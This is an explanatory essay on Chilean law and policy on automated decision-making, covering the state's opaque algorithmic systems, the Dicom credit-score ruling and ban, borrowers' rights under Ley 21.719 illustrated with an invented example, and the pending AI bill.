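In September 2025 the Transparency Council examined how much people can find out about the state's automated systems. It sent information requests to 18 central government bodies, asking about manuals, audits, outside designers and data protection. Ten said they had automated or semi-automated systems, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). These systems help run the state pension, school admissions, medical leave and the register that ranks households for benefits, among other things.

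Five bodies, all of which use such systems, did not give the Council everything it asked for: Fonasa, the pensions institute, the electoral service, the education undersecretariat and the social security regulator. The Council oversees access to information, so an ordinary applicant could hardly expect fuller answers.

The Council also checked websites for the special section that it recommends for describing these systems. Six of the ten bodies with systems lacked it. The Council then looked at ten other bodies that had the section. Three published information there, and seven declared that they had no such tools. Those seven may be right, but Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina report that in earlier surveys some services denied using systems that the press or official channels had already announced.

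In February 2019 the health ministry presented an algorithm to rank patients on waiting lists for conditions outside the state's guaranteed-care scheme. It named four regional health services and promised national information within months. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana later filed information requests about the project, and in 2023 the ministry's hospital undersecretariat replied that the work had been exploratory and did not bind the health network. No algorithm was running, and the researchers found little information on how the trial had been evaluated. A patient on one of those lists would have had difficulty learning whether a computer had affected their place.

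Donoso and Reusser's minimum standard is that the state may use personal data without consent but must inform people. That would have required more than this if the trial used identifiable patients' data. Ley 21.719 makes the duty to inform more specific. Article 14 ter requires controllers to publish the existence of automated decisions, meaningful information about their logic and the expected consequences, and article 21 applies this to public bodies. A body whose staff approve each result could argue that it makes no "automated decisions" and has nothing to publish under article 14 ter. The Council's 2024 recommendations are broader because they cover any system that assists an official as well as one that replaces them.

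Even where the duty applies, a pension claimant could read how the system works without having a right under article 8 bis to have a person review the result. The claimant would have to use the ordinary administrative and judicial remedies, which Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina say apply to algorithmic decisions as to any other act of the administration.

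## Credit scores, automated decisions and the AI bill

Private companies also make automated decisions about people, and article 8 bis does apply to those decisions. Donoso and Reusser illustrate the problem with the credit bureau Dicom. Besides listing unpaid debts, Dicom sold a "risk predictor", a score meant to show how likely a person was to pay. One input was the number of times third parties had looked the person up, and more look-ups lowered the score.

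According to the Academia Judicial text, Dicom defended this input by saying it added useful predictive value. Critics answered that there was no evidence that the information was objective or rational. It came from other people's actions, and anyone with a grudge could lower a person's score by running searches on them.

Dicom's claim is statistically plausible, since someone who has applied to six lenders in a month may well be short of money. But employers and landlords used Dicom too. The authors mention no adjustment for the reason behind each look-up, and without one, ten job applications would have counted the same as ten loan applications. One refusal would also have made another more likely, because a person turned down by one bank would go to another, whose look-up lowered the score again.

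Donoso and Reusser call the look-ups irrelevant data. If Dicom was right about their predictive value, relevance has to mean more than correlation with default. The critics' complaint suggests that relevant data might also have to reflect something people can control, such as whether they pay their debts, and people can't stop strangers from looking up their identity number.

### The ruling and the ban

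The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled against Dicom in case 3937-2010. It held that the predictor violated three constitutional guarantees: equality before the law, the protection of private life and honour, and the rule that legislation may not strip a right of its essence. The judges acknowledged that their rulings bind only the parties, but said the practice should stop because it could unjustly damage people's credit and image, no law authorised it, and no objective reasons supported it.

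Congress then added a paragraph to article 9 of Ley 19.628 through Ley 20.521 of July 2011 (misnumbered 20.591 in the paper). The paragraph prohibits predicting or evaluating commercial risk from anything other than objective information about arrears and protests, which are formal records that a cheque or promissory note went unpaid. Whoever holds an illegal score must delete it immediately and compensate for any harm.

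This ended the counting of look-ups, but it also excluded records of debts that people are paying, which lawyers call "positive information". A score built only on arrears cannot distinguish someone who has repaid three loans on time from someone who has never borrowed, because neither has any arrears. Fermandois (2024), in *Radiografía normativa a la información positiva*, traces the history of the rules on commercial and credit risk scores and argues that recent laws on financial data make it more important to interpret them correctly.

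### Why the authors think the ban backfired

Donoso and Reusser think the 2011 law was probably unnecessary and did damage. They start from the appeal court's view that the law of the time did not allow companies to build such profiles. Congress, reacting to one company's formula, then prohibited commercial risk scores unless they used only arrears and protests. By setting conditions for a lawful score, Congress accepted that companies could make scores, which Donoso and Reusser think legitimised profiling in general, along with a new category of personal data that they call *datos apreciativos*, or appraisal data. Because the conditions covered only commercial risk, they left every other kind of prediction unrestricted just as big data techniques were developing.

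Appraisal data, as they define the term, are data that a third party constructs by applying one or more algorithms to information about a person or the person's surroundings or activities. The algorithms need not be automated, so a points table that a clerk fills in by hand would also produce appraisal data.

The claim that the law was unnecessary is hard to accept. The court said its ruling bound only the parties, so Dicom could have kept scoring everyone else until each of them sued. Another panel of judges might also have ruled differently.

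The argument that Congress legitimised these predictions is more convincing, at least for credit. The court had relied on the lack of any legal authorisation, and after 2011 a bureau that used only arrears could cite article 9. It is less clear that the same paragraph authorised a supermarket to predict its customers' purchases. Banning one practice doesn't make similar ones lawful, and the general rules of Ley 19.628 still applied to them. The authors themselves insist that all such indicators must respect the general principles of data protection. Congress set no specific rule for other predictions, however, and the authors complain elsewhere that hardly anyone in Chile enforced the general ones.

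They give consumer targeting as an example of how those predictions can be used. Companies label people by their habits, beliefs and desires, then use the labels to predict what they will buy, or to persuade and condition them.

Ley 21.719, which Congress has postponed to October 2027, addresses much of this gap. The text in the Diario Oficial defines profiling as any automated processing that evaluates, analyses or predicts matters such as a person's work performance, finances, health, preferences, reliability or movements. It lets people object to profiling done only for direct marketing. The law also replaces the entire title of the 1999 statute that contained the 2011 ban, so any special limit on commercial risk scores will have to come from another provision. The new law's general principles still require personal data to be necessary, adequate and relevant to the purpose.

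### What a borrower could do about a score

The authors begin their own answer to Dicom by classifying a score as personal data, because it refers to an identified or identifiable person. That person therefore has the usual rights over it. The person can find out the score, the data that went into it and the weight of each factor. They can also ask for the score to be corrected or erased, or for access to it to be blocked if someone is using it abusively. If the decision was entirely automated, they can contest it too.

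Teresa Muñoz, an invented borrower, wants a loan to buy a delivery van. Her bank lends to people who score at least 600. The bureau uses a simplified version of Dicom's old formula. Everyone starts with 800 points and loses 150 for a debt in arrears and 20 each time someone looks up their credit record. Muñoz has one unpaid phone bill listed and eleven look-ups, mostly by landlords when she was searching for a flat. Her score is 800 − 150 − 220 = 430, so the bank refuses the loan.

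Suppose she paid the phone bill long ago. If she can see only her data, she will have the bill corrected and apply again. Her score will rise to 580, and the bank will refuse her again. If she could also see the weights, she would know that the look-ups lowered her score more than the bill did, and that without them she would have reached 650 even with the bill still listed. In Chile, since 2011, she could also have demanded that the score be deleted, because a commercial risk score may not include look-ups.

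Access to the weights is the most useful of these rights and the hardest to derive from the classification. The score of 430 is about Muñoz, but the rule that a look-up costs 20 points is the same for everyone, so a bureau could say that the rule is a trade secret and not her personal data. A better argument for access would rely on the paper's wider purpose, which is to let people question decisions that affect them. Ley 21.719 partly supports this argument. Article 5 entitles her to "significant information" about the logic applied, if the processing falls under article 8 bis. But a bureau might say it had complied by telling her that arrears and look-ups both lower a score, which would not have saved her the second application.

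The right to correction is also limited, because a credit score is a forecast. Muñoz can show that the phone bill is wrong, and the bureau would then have to recalculate her score. But if the score means that one in five people like her will default, her repaying the loan does not prove it false. Article 6 of the new law allows correction of data that are inaccurate, outdated or incomplete, so she will usually have to challenge the data or the calculation.

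### When an employee approves the computer's answer

Donoso and Reusser limit the right to contest a decision to decisions that are "one hundred per cent" automated. A bank could easily get around this right by having an employee confirm each refusal with a click, two hundred in a morning, and then saying that a person had decided. The employee might have no information except the score and no authority to depart from it.

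Article 8 bis is worded more broadly. It gives people the right to object to, and not to be subject to, decisions "based on" automated processing, including profiling, that have legal effects on them or affect them significantly. The European article it is modelled on covers decisions "based *solely*" on such processing, but the Chilean text omits "solely". Muñoz could therefore argue that a refusal based on her score is covered even though an employee clicked.

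Taken literally, though, the wording would also cover a loan officer who interviews the applicant for an hour, reads her accounts and gives the score some weight. A sensible line would depend on whether the employee could overrule the score and sometimes did. The bank should have figures on how often employees overrule it. If they confirmed all of last year's 10,000 automated refusals, their review was nominal.

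In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, on a complaint against the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the European rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The ruling does not bind Chile, but the authors argue that Chilean judges should read their statute in light of European law. If they did, Muñoz could challenge the bureau, which knows how the formula works, and the bank employee's click would make little difference.

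The exceptions may matter more to her than the word "solely". The right does not apply if the decision is necessary to make or perform a contract with her, if she gave prior express consent, or if a law provides for the decision with safeguards. A bank will say that it needs the score to decide whether to sign a loan contract, and it may put a consent box on the application form. Consent must be free, so a mandatory box is open to challenge. Banks made loans long before automated scoring existed, which weakens the bank's claim that the score is necessary, but a lender that promises small loans within minutes has a better case.

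Even where an exception applies, the company must provide safeguards. Muñoz can ask for an explanation, have a person intervene, give her side and request a review. A reviewer who learned that the look-ups came from a search for a flat could overrule the score. But the article does not oblige the bank to lend to her, and a reviewer who repeats the score would leave the decision unchanged.

### Bias that one person cannot see

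The paper describes machine learning as a process in which developers train a system on historical data, give it rules of calculation and compare its output with known results. The system can go wrong because the training sample is partial, unrepresentative or false, or because the factors have the wrong weights. The paper adds that a common criticism of these systems is that people can see neither the data used nor the formula.

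Their example is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on the profiles of people who had held its jobs. They say it learned that managers should be white men with an elite education. Reuters, which made the tool public in 2018, reported a bias against women, including graduates of two all-women's colleges, but not a bias by race or towards an elite education.

The example also shows a weakness in relying on individual rights. Every record in Amazon's training data could have been accurate, in which case no rejected applicant would have had anything to correct. A woman who saw her own score would not know whether a man with the same record had scored higher, because finding that out requires comparing many people's results. Article 15 ter of the new law helps a little by requiring an impact assessment before extensive profiling with significant legal effects, but the company does the assessment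 itself.

### The AI bill and the National AI Policy

No public statement by Donoso on the AI bill or the National AI Policy has been found. The government launched the policy in October 2021 and updated it in 2024. Its goals are to build skills and infrastructure, encourage the development and use of AI, and address the ethics and regulation of AI.

The AI bill of May 2024 sorts systems by use into four risk levels. As introduced, it gave the Agency the power to impose sanctions, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reports that the bill bans social scoring and harmful manipulation, provides for audits of high-risk systems and sets fines of up to 20,000 UTM. It would put stricter duties on AI in education, employment, health and public order. These duties would cover a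 recruitment tool like Amazon's, but CNN Chile's list of areas does not mention credit.

Gandolfi (2026) reports in *Ley de IA en Chile* that a Senate committee approved the bill in general on 26 October 2026 and proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The content could still change completely, because President José Antonio Kast's government has been preparing a full substitute. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), the substitute would drop the risk categories.
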